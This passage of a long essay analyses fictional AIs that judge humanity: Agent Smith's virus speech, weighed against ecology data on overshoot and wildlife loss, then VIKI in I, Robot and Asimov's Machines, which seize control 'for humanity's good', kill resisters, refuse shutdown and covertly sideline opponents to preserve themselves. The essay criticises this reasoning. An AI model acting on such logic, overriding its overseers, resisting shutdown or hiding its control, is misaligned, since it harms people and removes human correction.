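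In this account, the machines' grievance is that people enslaved them and tried to kill them. Matrix Wiki quotes the narrator calling man "the architect of his own demise", but man's fault is cruelty to machines, and nature is ruined only as a result of the war. Unlike Skynet, the machines also tried milder remedies, including exile and diplomacy. Their bomb is harder to defend, since the war was already over.

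Person (2003), in *The Animatrix*, credits the Wachowskis with writing the short and treats its history as definitive, though he thinks it is foolish. He points out that rain would soon wash a smokescreen out of the sky. He also says human batteries violate the second law of thermodynamics. A body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

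In the two sequels of 2003, Smith behaves like the virus he had compared humans to. He breaks free of the machines' control and copies himself onto other people and programs until he has taken over nearly everyone in the Matrix. Neo then goes to the machines' city to offer a truce. He warns their leader, as quoted in Filmsite's *Greatest Movie Series*, that Smith will soon "spread through this city as he spread through the Matrix." Smith had accused humans of the same behavior, multiplying until they use up one area and then needing another. Neo, a human, provides the cure when he lets Smith turn him into another copy, which allows the machines to delete them all.

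Smith's hypocrisy undermines his idea that spreading unchecked is unique to one defective species, since he is a program and does the same thing as soon as nothing restrains him. His description of people could still be accurate.

### Villain, critic or parody

Many viewers take the speech as typical of a villain. In *More Matrix Anthropology*, Ballor sets it beside a passage by the writer Oliver "Buzz" Thomas, who compares humanity to a cancer consuming its host, and then refers readers to a "Misanthropy Quiz". The comparison embarrasses Thomas but doesn't show that he is wrong, because villains can get their facts right. Unlike Smith, Thomas also says that cancer "has an excuse: No brain." He blames people because they could do better, whereas Smith's cure makes sense only if they can't.

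Terentowicz-Fotyga (2018), in *The Logic of "Both/And" in The Matrix*, takes Smith much more seriously. She reads the film through posthumanism, here the view that humans do not rank above other beings. She argues that people refused to treat machines as equals and then destroyed the Earth's ecosystem to win a war, and that the machines responded with an order that wastes nothing. She concludes that, for anyone who stops privileging humans, it is "fully justified" to see that order as a solution to a disaster people caused. She thinks the film also supports the opposite reading, in which Neo's awakening restores the free and self-aware individual, and that it leaves both readings open.

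Her case for the machines' efficiency relies partly on a line in which Morpheus calls humans "easily renewable and completely recyclable". That line isn't in Scraps from the Loft's transcript of the scene, where Morpheus describes the feeding of the dead to the living as "pure horrifying precision". (The Wachowskis told fans in 1999 that it was "a statement on recycling", apparently as a joke.) Person's objection to the batteries is also a problem for her case, because a power source that uses more energy than it supplies isn't efficient. Even if humans are no better than other creatures, it doesn't follow that machines may farm them, and the film doesn't show other creatures gaining anything from the arrangement.

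Her claim that the film leaves Smith's criticism unanswered is better supported. Morpheus doesn't dispute it, and right after the word "cure" the film cuts to Neo, who asks for "Guns. Lots of guns." At the end, Neo promises to show people a world of limitless possibilities, which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried about limits.

Other critics see Smith as a satire of authority. In the Los Angeles Times' *The movies went soft on AI*, Manuel Betancourt calls him a "monotone parody of FBI G-men" and a fitting symbol of AI as a corporate weapon against workers. Hugo Weaving's performance as Smith supports this reading. According to GameSpot's list of facts about the film, Weaving gave Smith the authoritative but neutral voice of a newscaster, and Laurence Fishburne, who played Morpheus, compared him to the American news anchor Walter Cronkite. Weaving told Dark Horizons that when he first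 read one of Smith's scenes, he found the character "really quite cool, very funny".

The satire explains why Smith sounds so sure of himself, and why an official might describe troublesome people as a disease. It explains what he says less well, since a corporate enforcer would have little reason to complain that people consume too much. A post on a course blog at Emory University describes Smith as trusting the system "deeply and blindly", but he tells Morpheus that he hates the Matrix and wants to get out. Betancourt sees this side of him too, in the exasperation and even desperation in his eyes once he loses his sunglasses.

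The Wachowskis have mostly declined to settle such questions. Lana Wachowski told the American Society of Cinematographers that they set out to make "an intellectual action movie" and put in as many ideas as they could. When the studio wanted a directors' commentary for a boxed set, the Wachowskis had the philosophers Ken Wilber and Cornel West record one instead. Lana Wachowski says in a conversation published by Integral Life that viewers should "inspect it and pursue it" themselves.

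On balance, the story rejects Smith's cure, machine rule, far more clearly than his claim that humans are a virus. It presents machine rule as horrific and turns Smith himself into a kind of virus, but humans are the ones who scorched the sky, and nobody in the first film defends humanity's record.

### The speech without the film

People who quote the speech usually leave out the scene around it. Movie Quotes and More wrongly says that Smith delivers it to Neo, who isn't in the room. Without the scene, readers don't learn about the human farms or Smith's disgust, and the speech reads as a short, confident statement about ecology. The physicist Max Tegmark has also quoted the speech in discussing AI risk.

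The speech's influence on the slogan "we are the virus", which spread online in the spring of 2020, is harder to establish. As COVID-19 lockdowns emptied the streets, a Twitter account using the name of the environmental group Extinction Rebellion declared that the Earth was healing and that "Humans are the disease!" A wave of mocking imitations followed, including one that celebrated the return of rental scooters to a river. IFLScience credits the post with setting them off and reports that the group disowned the account. Historian of science Caitlin Kossmann, writing for the American Historical Association (2024), instead traces the jokes to false reports that dolphins had returned to the canals of Venice.

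Neither account mentions *The Matrix*, which gave the comparison a memorable speaker but didn't originate it. Kossmann connects the jokes with the population fears of the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Brunner wrote *The Sheep Look Up*. She also notes that James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life helps keep the Earth habitable, titled a chapter of a 1991 book "The People Plague".

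At least some people thought of Smith during the pandemic. In April 2020, commenters on a blog post about the virus scene discussed the new disease. One quoted a reminder that Smith is the villain and replied, "With the passage of time, the narrative isn't as clear."

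## Whether Agent Smith's ecology is right

In his speech, Smith claims that every mammal except humans instinctively reaches a balance with its surroundings, and that humans spread as a virus does. A biologist can check both claims, and both are mostly wrong. The damage he complains of is real, though, and his case would have been stronger if he had described only that damage.

### What stops a population growing

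Ecologists usually start with the logistic equation, a simple model of growth where resources are limited:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals, t is time, and dN/dt is how fast N changes. The growth rate, r, is births minus deaths per animal when resources are plentiful. The carrying capacity, K, is the number of animals the environment can support indefinitely. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially at rate r. As N nears K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops.

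The result resembles the "natural equilibrium" in Smith's speech, but no instinct produces it. Animals in this model breed as fast as they can until hunger, disease or predators stop them. The bracket stands for these limits, which cause more deaths or prevent more births as numbers rise.

The model also assumes that crowding slows population growth immediately, which isn't true when food regrows slowly. Animals that arrive in fresh country can eat decades of accumulated growth. This store of food lets their numbers rise above K, which depends on how much regrows each year. By the time the store runs out, there are far too many animals, and they may have damaged the plants enough to lower K as well. Growth beyond what the surroundings can support is called overshoot, and it is usually followed by a crash.

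One way to add the delay to the equation is to replace the N inside the bracket with the number of animals alive τ years earlier. If r times τ is more than about 0.37, the population overshoots K before it settles. Above about 1.57, it rises and falls indefinitely. Fast breeders that live on slow-growing food are therefore especially likely to overshoot.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 128 square miles in the Bering Sea. They were emergency food for the crew of a radio station, according to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, but the crew soon left without shooting any. The reindeer had no predators and a thick mat of lichen, their favorite winter food. The biologist David Klein counted them on three later visits and published the results in *The Introduction,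 Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968).

| Year | Reindeer | Per square mile | Change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 0.2 | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 10.5 | Up 34% a year on average |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 46.9 | Up 28% a year on average |
| 1966 | 42 | 0.3 | Down 99%, almost certainly in one winter |

Over the 19 years of growth, the herd's continuous growth rate, r, was ln(6,000/29)/19, or about 0.28 a year. This is equivalent to about 32% compounded annually, and the herd doubled roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, a delay of only 16 months in the brake on growth would be enough to cause overshoot, and lichen takes far longer than that to grow back.

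By 1963 the lichen on the old wintering grounds was rarely more than a centimeter deep, compared with 8 to 12 centimeters on a neighboring island without reindeer. An early estimate that Klein cites put the safe maximum at 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, and St Matthew had well over twice that. Adult females weighed 38% less than in 1957, but the herd was still growing. Nearly all of it starved in the winter of 1963–64. Klein found no trace of fat in the bones he examined, and no calves among the survivors. All but one of the survivors were apparently female, the lone male probably couldn't breed, and the herd later died out.

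Biologists disagree about what killed the reindeer. Klein blamed a combination of overgrazed lichen, crowding, poor condition and extreme snow. Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, think the snow alone would have killed them. They point out that Klein's evidence of falling births came from comparing the wrong samples, and that the herd had about 60 calves per 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963. They also cite caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, which lost 83% of their population in one winter even though there were only about three caribou per 100 square kilometers.

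Against this, Klein noted that the reindeer on St Paul Island, about 250 miles away, survived the same winter well despite record snow there. This doesn't settle the matter, because the weather on St Matthew may have been worse, but it makes a combination of causes more plausible. The dispute hardly affects Smith's claim, since Miller and colleagues agree that the reindeer had stripped the lichen and that a decline would have come eventually. If reindeer had an instinct for equilibrium, it should have taken effect before they stripped the lichen.

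Reindeer have done better elsewhere. On South Georgia, in the far South Atlantic, the introduced reindeer population had apparently leveled off at about 4,000 by the late 1950s. These reindeer presumably had the same instincts as those on St Matthew, so the difference was probably due to the islands. Klein mentions South Georgia's milder winters.

### Hares, voles and rabbits

Snowshoe hare populations rise and fall without human intervention in the northern forests of North America, where the hares are native. Their numbers peak every 8 to 11 years and vary between 5-fold and 25-fold, according to *Patterns and potential drivers of intraspecific variability*, a study of the hares' body chemistry. Smith could blame the reindeer crash on human interference, since people put the reindeer on St Matthew, but that objection doesn't apply to the hares.

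As the hares multiply, so do the lynx that eat them, but with a delay because breeding takes time. Eventually lynx and other predators become numerous enough to reduce the hare population, and then the lynx run short of food and decline too. *Does coat colour influence survival?* reports that predators cause at least 90% of hare deaths at a study site in Yukon. Food also matters, because hungry hares breed less and take more risks. *Genetic sampling for estimating density of common species*, which counted hares in Montana, notes that the same species cycles much less in the contiguous United States, so the outcome seems to depend on the place, as it did with the reindeer.

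*Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles* describes an experiment in northern Europe that tested more directly what a mammal does without predators. Researchers fenced predators out of some plots and left others open. Within about a year, the fenced voles reached more than 20 times the numbers outside. The following winter they ran out of food and crashed almost to zero. The fence also kept voles from leaving, which would make overcrowding worse. Even so, the population did not level off before the food ran out.

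Predators can deplete their own food supply too. Four wolves introduced to Coronation Island, Alaska, in 1960 increased to 13 within four years and ate most of the deer. By 1968 one wolf was left, according to Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*.

Rabbits in Australia come closest to Smith's account of humans, because they had new land to move to. A settler released a few in 1859 for hunting. *Rooting Out Invasive Species* reports that there were millions within a decade, and that they stripped the plants that had held the soil in place. They spread across the continent by moving into an area, multiplying, eating it bare and moving to another.

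A few mammals fit Smith's description better. Klein thought that roe deer in Europe and the Uganda kob, an African antelope, had evolved behavior that helps keep their numbers stable. But Smith said "every mammal", and some of the best-studied ones don't behave as he says. Where their numbers do stay in balance, it is mainly because of hunger, disease and predators.

### Why a virus is a poor comparison

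A virus is a packet of genetic material, usually in a coat of protein, that can reproduce only inside a living cell. It depends on living hosts, not on a landscape it can use up and leave. If it kills its hosts before infecting others, it dies with them. Many viruses persist without doing much harm. Most adults carry the Epstein–Barr virus, for instance, and few ever notice.

The harm a virus does can depend on its host, as the myxoma virus shows. In the American rabbits that are its natural hosts, it usually causes a growth on the skin, from which mosquitoes carry it to other rabbits. In European rabbits, which belong to a different group, the proteins that let it persist in the skin cripple the whole immune system, and the animals die. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus and its relatives, adds that many outbreaks in a new species must burn out, sometimes because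 the virus is too deadly to keep spreading or the population is too small.

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control the country's rabbits, which by then probably numbered in the hundreds of millions. In some places it killed at least 99% of them. Within two years, the virologist Frank Fenner showed that the released strain had evolved into many variants, mostly milder ones, and that the rabbits were becoming resistant. The usual explanation for the milder strains is that a rabbit that takes longer to die gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

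*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) collects tests of wild rabbits from 1950 to 1995. One of the milder strains still killed 88% of rabbits with no inherited resistance. Resistance also greatly reduced deaths. The original strain had killed more than 99% of rabbits, but by 1961 it killed only 71% of those from one district of Victoria. Rabbit numbers partly recovered, but in the early 1990s there were still only perhaps a twentieth as many on farmland as before the virus was released.

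So the virus and its host adjusted to each other to some extent, but an enormous number of rabbits died in the process, and neither species had any instinct to adjust. Smith calls people a virus, but his description of them fits the rabbits much better than the virus that killed them. *Was Agent Smith Right?*, an essay by jackrabbitrocks, makes a similar correction, arguing that Smith is describing an invasive species and that most living things would become one if they had the chance.

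### What Smith gets right

According to the essay, people also differ from invasive species such as rabbits, which usually benefit from a lack of predators or a good supply of food that they did nothing to bring about. People kill the predators and grow the food themselves. In terms of the logistic equation, they keep raising their own carrying capacity, K, which often harms other species.

In the 1850s, the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million metric tons in total, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tons. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million tons, around 5% of the total, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). All wild land mammals today weigh about as much as African elephants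 alone did in 1850. The older figures depend on limited data, but only a very large error would change the overall pattern.

Extinction counts look less dramatic. *Circling the drain* reports that biologists have recorded a little under 700 vertebrate species as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years, roughly 1% of known vertebrates. The true number is higher, since many species disappear before anyone describes them. The count also leaves out species that survive in much smaller numbers. About 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, while the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%.

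*Circling the drain* also estimates that people have altered 70% of the land where plants could grow. Livestock alone take up more than a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, a review of how farming and wildlife affect each other.

Blaming all this on modern industry, which would be one of Kidd's confinement strategies, is only a partial defense of humanity. Our World in Data reports an estimated fall of about 85% in the biomass of wild mammals over the last 100,000 years, particularly since people spread around the world. Much of that fall came before factories, and some of it before farming. jackrabbitrocks lists early cases, including the dwarf elephants and hippos of Cyprus, which disappeared about 10,000 years ago. The cause of some of these extinctions is still disputed because the climate was also changing, but Smith could fairly say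 that the problem is old.

### What he leaves out

People are having fewer children while food is more plentiful than it has ever been, which contradicts Smith's claim that they multiply until they have used everything up. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the average number of children per woman at 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. More than half of all countries are already below 2.1, the number that keeps a population steady in the long run. The UN expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and then to fall slightly by 2100.

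The peak could come much sooner. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at 2056 and think world fertility has already dropped below replacement. Whichever date is right, the St Matthew reindeer kept breeding until they starved, whereas people have slowed down without a famine. This is the opposite of what Smith describes, though it doesn't come from an instinct for equilibrium, since most couples who stop at two children aren't thinking about the Earth's carrying capacity.

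Fewer births alone won't repair the damage, because a smaller population can still consume more. Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* reports that Li Junhua, the UN's under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, called the lower population peak a hopeful sign for the environment but said other reductions would still be necessary.

Consumption is also very unequal, which Smith ignores when he speaks of "you humans". The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the top 10% of emitters were responsible for 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the bottom half for 12%. There is hardly any such inequality among viruses or reindeer. The number of people is a poor guide to the harm they do, whereas the size of a reindeer herd is a good guide to how much it will eat, because one reindeer eats about as much as another.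 Unlike Smith's argument, the calculations by Dr. Grey's computers in *The Sheep Look Up* account for this inequality.

Not every society has worn out its land. Before Columbus, people in the Amazon made patches of dark soil, rich in charcoal and waste, that are still more fertile than the ground around them. On the Pacific coast of Canada, Indigenous communities built low rock walls near the tide line, creating flatter beaches where more clams could grow. These cases don't cancel the extinctions, and some of the peoples who managed their land well may have hunted animals to extinction earlier in their history. But they do show that humans can live in a place without using it up, so the failing is, in Kidd's terms, widespread but not ubiquitous.

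### From harm to removal

If Smith had cited the figures on wild mammals instead of making biological claims, he would have established only the first of the four steps in the machines' argument, that humanity does great harm.

The figures mostly reflect particular practices. Industrial whaling, largely in the mid-twentieth century, caused much of the decline in marine mammals. A fairly small number of fleets did the killing, and most people alive at the time had no direct part in it, so the fitting remedy is to stop whaling.

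Whaling shows that people can stop, though Smith might say they are incapable of it. Governments began to restrict whaling in the 1960s, and a ban on commercial hunting of the great whales took effect in 1986. Marine mammals have since partly recovered, to about 40 million tons, compared with about 130 million in 1850. Ron Milo, whose laboratory produced the estimates, stresses how partial this recovery is and says it would have been far better not to hunt vulnerable populations in the first place. He is right, and restraint will not restore the world of 1850. But even a partial recovery is evidence against the third step of the argument, that nothing short of removing people will work.

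The release of myxoma is a harder case for humanity's defenders. Australians decided that rabbits were ruining the land and released a lethal virus to kill them, which is close to what Smith means by a cure. Anyone who approves of the release needs a reason why a machine may not do the same to people. Human intelligence is a risky reason, because a machine may be more intelligent than people, as Proteus is in *Demon Seed*.

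A better reason is that people can change their behavior without being killed. They have done so in response to persuasion, taxes and evidence, none of which work on rabbits. Doing harm also doesn't cancel a person's moral standing, meaning the claim to have their own interests count. Courts stop, fine and sometimes imprison polluters, but nobody concludes from this that it would be acceptable to kill the polluters' children. Smith's plan would kill those children, along with everyone else too young or too poor to have done much damage. Some people think the rabbits also had moral standing and that the release wronged them, in which case it is a poor precedent for doing the same to anyone else.

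Ecocentrists can reply that valuing a forest for its own sake doesn't mean ranking it above people. After the charge of "environmental fascism", Callicott revised his position and argued that the land ethic adds to older duties rather than replacing them. In his view, duties to fellow humans generally come first because the human community is older and closer, although a vital interest can outweigh a trivial one. That ranking is less help against a machine, which was never a member of the human community. But even for a machine, if living things have value of their own, so do the eight billion humans among them.

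Ecocentrists can want far fewer people without wanting anyone killed. Arne Næss and the American philosopher George Sessions wrote in 1984 that other forms of life need a substantial decrease in the human population to flourish. They expected the decrease to take a long time, and a population can shrink through lower birth rates alone. According to the UN, the populations of 63 countries and areas, with more than a quarter of the world's people, had already peaked by 2024.

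## VIKI in I, Robot, 2004, and control for humanity's own good

VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, wants people to survive, unlike Agent Smith, who wants them gone. Yet by the end of the film, her robots are forcing people indoors and attacking those who resist. Her makers gave her three rules to prevent robots from hurting people, and she insists that she is following them.

### The Three Laws and how they rank

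The rules are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared together in his short story "Runaround" in 1942. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to improve robot behavior, reproduces the exact wording. In substance, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
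3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

A robot should therefore refuse an order to hit someone, but walk into a furnace if its owner tells it to.

In "Runaround" the ranking is less strict than it looks. A man on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law, and the danger pushes it away about as hard as the order pulls it in. It circles the pool until another man risks his own life. The First Law then outweighs the other two, and the robot comes to save him.

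In "Little Lost Robot", Asimov removes the First Law's duty to prevent harm because robots keep destroying themselves to rescue workers from radiation that isn't really dangerous. The change stops the rescues, but a robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

The story collection *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which four giant computers called the Machines run the world's economy. War, famine and unemployment are over, but small things are going wrong. World Steel is producing too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit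 them. He plans to outlaw the Society, which he admits will mean "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties".

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors, because a Machine learns how far each executive tends to disobey and adjusts its instructions to compensate. She thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Because they work for everyone, she says, their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity", with the same clause about inaction. Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would cause the most disruption. The Machines therefore protect themselves first, by quietly easing their opponents out of important jobs.

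Self-preservation is the lowest of the Three Laws, but Calvin says it has become the Machines' "first care". They protect themselves for humanity's sake, so it is an instrumental goal. Skynet also acts against people who might switch it off, but the Machines' methods are much gentler. An engineer loses his post on the canal, and a factory manager takes a lesser job at the plant that put his own out of business. Calvin says a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only "to save a greater number".

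All this is a guess, as Calvin admits, and it would be hard to disprove. When Byerley had someone ask a Machine about the steel problem, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would make people unhappy, which the Machines cannot allow. But a Machine without enough data might have given the same answer.

Calvin also points out that nobody knows what is ultimately good for humanity. It might be a farming society "with less culture and less people", and the Machines would then have to lead everyone there, preferably without telling them. Smith would approve of the smaller population, but Calvin is concerned only with human happiness.

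### The Zeroth Law

Asimov turned Calvin's rule into a formal law in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law, so numbered because it outranks the First, forbids a robot to injure humanity or let humanity come to harm through inaction. The other laws each gain an exception, so a robot may injure a human being if sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law.

Asimov's robots find the new law very hard to apply. Giskard, the first to act on it, lets a plot go ahead that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he expects this to drive people to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure this is for the best, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), his successor, Daneel, calls humanity "an abstraction" and admits that robots can judge an injury to a person but could never decide in practice what injures humanity.

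Researchers still use the rule. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to follow all four laws, "prioritizing humanity over individuals".

### How VIKI gets from "a human being" to "humanity"

VIKI explains herself near the end of the film to Del Spooner, the detective who has tracked her down, to a younger Susan Calvin, and to Sonny, a robot who can choose whether to obey the Laws. Shapiro, in *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, quotes the speech at length. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

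1. People have made robots responsible for their safety.
2. People wage wars, poison the Earth and keep finding new ways to destroy themselves. If nobody stops them, they will die out.
3. Robots could stop them, so doing nothing would allow harm, which the First Law forbids.
4. Stopping them means limiting everyone's freedom and sacrificing some people.
5. The First Law protects humanity as a whole, so it permits the sacrifice.

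Step 2 is a forecast, and VIKI gives little evidence for it. Even if she is right, step 5 doesn't follow from the Law as Asimov wrote it. The Law protects "a human being", which means each person separately, so protecting most people doesn't excuse harming one. VIKI replaces "a human being" with "humanity", which can be better off overall even if some of its members die. This lets her weigh one person's life against other people's. She presents the change as progress: "As I have evolved, so has my understanding of the three laws."

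Narrowing the definition of "human" can be just as dangerous. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) describes an Asimov story in which robots recognize only one group of people as human and commit genocide against everyone else while obeying the Laws.

VIKI's new reading of the Laws also makes her very hard to stop. The Second Law requires her to obey people only when doing so doesn't conflict with the First, and she now counts any order that would end her rule as harmful to humanity. She can therefore refuse to lift the curfew and resist being switched off.

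VIKI's reasons also differ from Smith's. She mentions pollution only once, between war and self-destruction, and she calls the planet "your Earth", as though the damage matters because people live there. Smith calls humans a disease, while VIKI calls them children and says "We must save you from yourselves." People accept milder versions of this reasoning when parents lock the medicine cabinet or governments require seat belts. A critic of VIKI therefore has to explain where protection should stop, which makes her argument harder to dismiss than Smith's.

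### What a count of deaths leaves out

Suppose that VIKI expects wars to kill 10 million people, because she sees a 1% chance of a war that would kill a billion. A worldwide curfew would prevent any such war, but her robots would kill 1,000 people who resist it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | With the curfew | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resisters killed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected deaths in war | 0 | 10 million |
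| People who lose their freedom | 8 billion | 0 |

If VIKI wants to minimize expected deaths, she looks only at the first two rows and chooses the curfew, which saves 9,999,000 lives on average. She would choose it even if it prevented only one in a thousand of the war deaths, since that would still be 10,000 people.

A similar gap appears when researchers try to write the First Law as mathematics. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) starts from an agent whose "sole preferences" are to keep someone else from harm. Unless its designers count lost freedom as a harm, such an agent would sacrifice any amount of that person's freedom for a little more safety.

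Counting the loss of freedom can reverse the result. Suppose that living under the curfew is as bad for each person as a 1-in-800 chance of dying. For eight billion people, that is equivalent to 10 million deaths. Adding the 1,000 resisters makes the curfew slightly worse than the risk of war. But this doesn't help much against VIKI's actual forecast of extinction. If she were certain of it, the expected deaths without a curfew would be eight billion, and freedom would have to be worth almost as much as life to outweigh them.

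Consent is harder to put in the table. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, because the patient hasn't agreed to it. On this view, the need for consent limits what VIKI may do to people, however many lives she expects to save. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will disagree, and to oppose VIKI's plan will have to dispute her forecast instead.

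*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses replacing the Laws with numerical values for outcomes. In its example, a robot must decide whether to shoot at a hitman who threatens a victim. Each man has three possible outcomes, so the robot consults a table of nine combinations. This settles the conflicts that the Laws leave open, but someone still has to decide what to put in the table. If nobody gave freedom a value, VIKI would still make the same mistake.

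The film includes a smaller calculation of the same kind. Spooner distrusts robots because one pulled him from the water after a car crash and left a 12-year-old girl to drown. Time's *ROBOT* (2007) explains that the robot calculated that he was more likely to survive. Spooner gives the odds as 45% for himself and 11% for the girl, and he thinks the robot should have saved her anyway. The robot is easier to defend than VIKI because it could save only one of them and didn't cause the crash, while VIKI's robots kill people who would otherwise have been in no immediate danger.

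### Asimov's doubt and the film's verdict

When Calvin finishes explaining the Machines, Byerley cries "How horrible!" and she answers "Perhaps how wonderful!" Deseret News (2026) concludes that Asimov leaves the decision to the reader, though the story leans toward Calvin, who gets the last word. Googe (2017) notes that Asimov still believed after the Second World War that technology could help prevent conflict. But right after Calvin's speech the fire in the room goes out, leaving only "a curl of smoke", an image that seems at odds with her prediction that all wars will end.

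The film leaves no such doubt. Christianity Today's review says that it turns Asimov's nearly utopian ending "on its head", and approves on the grounds that losing control of our fate would be a nightmare. The review also complains that the film's machines abandon all subtlety, though subtlety would have been more logical. This is a serious objection to VIKI's plan as well as to the script, because her argument holds only if nothing milder will work. Asimov's Machines follow almost the same rule, and they keep the peace while harming only a few careers.

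VIKI's violence also makes her easier to condemn than the Machines. Her victims know what is happening and can fight back, whereas the Machines hide their control so that nobody will object, and Calvin says nobody could stop them anyway. Someone who opposes VIKI only because she kills people would have little reason to oppose the Machines.

The film's origins explain part of the difference. Bullard and Weiss report in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation* that the plot came from *Hardwired*, a murder mystery that Jeff Vintar wrote in the 1990s. The villain was a smiling computer named Hector until the studio asked for VIKI instead. The A.V. Club's *Critics were wrong about the Will Smith “adaptation” of I, Robot* argues that the film still honors the spirit of Asimov's work. VIKI's reasoning is the best evidence for this, since it is much closer to Asimov's fiction,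 particularly "The Evitable Conflict," than the film's car chases are.

Sonny gives the film's most direct answer to VIKI. He pretends to join her and takes Calvin hostage, then winks at Spooner to show he is bluffing. When VIKI asks whether he sees the logic of her plan, he says he does, but it seems too heartless. His reply makes more sense as a complaint that her logic leaves something out. It is weak as an argument, because VIKI could reply that letting millions die in wars is more heartless.

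Alfred Lanning, the scientist who built Sonny, discovered VIKI's plan but couldn't warn anyone while she was watching him. He ordered Sonny to kill him so that Spooner would investigate. The film treats this as a noble sacrifice, so it evidently accepts that one person may die to save many. The plot suggests that Lanning's death differs from those of VIKI's victims because he chose it.

### Whether VIKI broke her Laws

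VIKI can be read as a machine with a misspecified goal or as one that simply broke its rules. Good evidence supports the second reading. The First Law forbids injuring a human being, and VIKI injures many people. She also reprograms the newest robots to let them ignore the Laws when a human is hostile, which should have been unnecessary if the Laws allowed what she was doing. Singer quotes an advertisement for the film that read "Rules were made to be broken."

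In an earlier draft of Vintar's screenplay, available on SimplyScripts, Hector exploits a gap in the Laws of Robotics, whereas VIKI has to rewrite one of them. Hector kills a scientist with a machine assembled from robot parts. One part holds the man's head, another opens his mouth, and another positions the gun. None of these actions is fatal by itself, so Spooner concludes that "there was no violation of the Laws of Robotics." Asimov had used a similar trick in his novel *The Naked Sun*, where a criminal divides a crime among several robots.

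But VIKI couldn't have obeyed the First Law to the letter either. A household robot can manage the duty to prevent harm because it can help only the few people near it. VIKI controls robots all over the country and can foresee wars, so she could prevent an enormous amount of harm, and she violates the Law if she fails to prevent even some of it. When she can prevent harm only by injuring someone, she breaks the Law whether or not she acts. Lanning foresees this in the film. In a recording he leaves for Spooner, he says that revolution is the only logical outcome of the Three Laws.

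The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, also blamed the Laws themselves and launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" to coincide with the film's release. Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, called the film's constraints "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking as an approach to moral AI".

The misspecified goal is probably the better explanation. VIKI did break the First Law as written, but the law had given her a duty she couldn't carry out without breaking it. Stricter enforcement could prevent a repeat if the rule were good, but it doesn't help when the rule itself is bad, as the obedient humanoids of "With Folded Hands" show.

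One possible fix is to split the First Law and change the order, so that a robot must first avoid injuring people, then obey them, and only then prevent harm. Under these rules, VIKI could not have used force, and Spooner could have ended the curfew by ordering her to lift it. However, anyone could also order a robot to stand by while a child drowned.

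## The Day the Earth Stood Still, from the nuclear warning of 1951 to the ecological verdict of 2008

Unlike VIKI, whose authority comes from laws that people wrote, the robot in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* comes from another world, and people have no say in what it does. The story has three main versions: Harry Bates's magazine story "Farewell to the Master" (1940), Robert Wise's film (1951), and Scott Derrickson's remake (2008). With each new version, the robot loses authority and the judgment on humanity gets harsher.

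| | Bates, 1940 | Wise, 1951 | Derrickson, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | One visitor, Klaatu | Other planets | The Earth's other species |
| Offense | One man's crime | Taking violence into space | The way people now live |
| Penalty | None | Destruction of the Earth, if people attack | Extermination, already decided, then reduced to the loss of technology |
| Robot's role | Master | Police officer whom nobody can overrule | Weapon |

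### The robot as master

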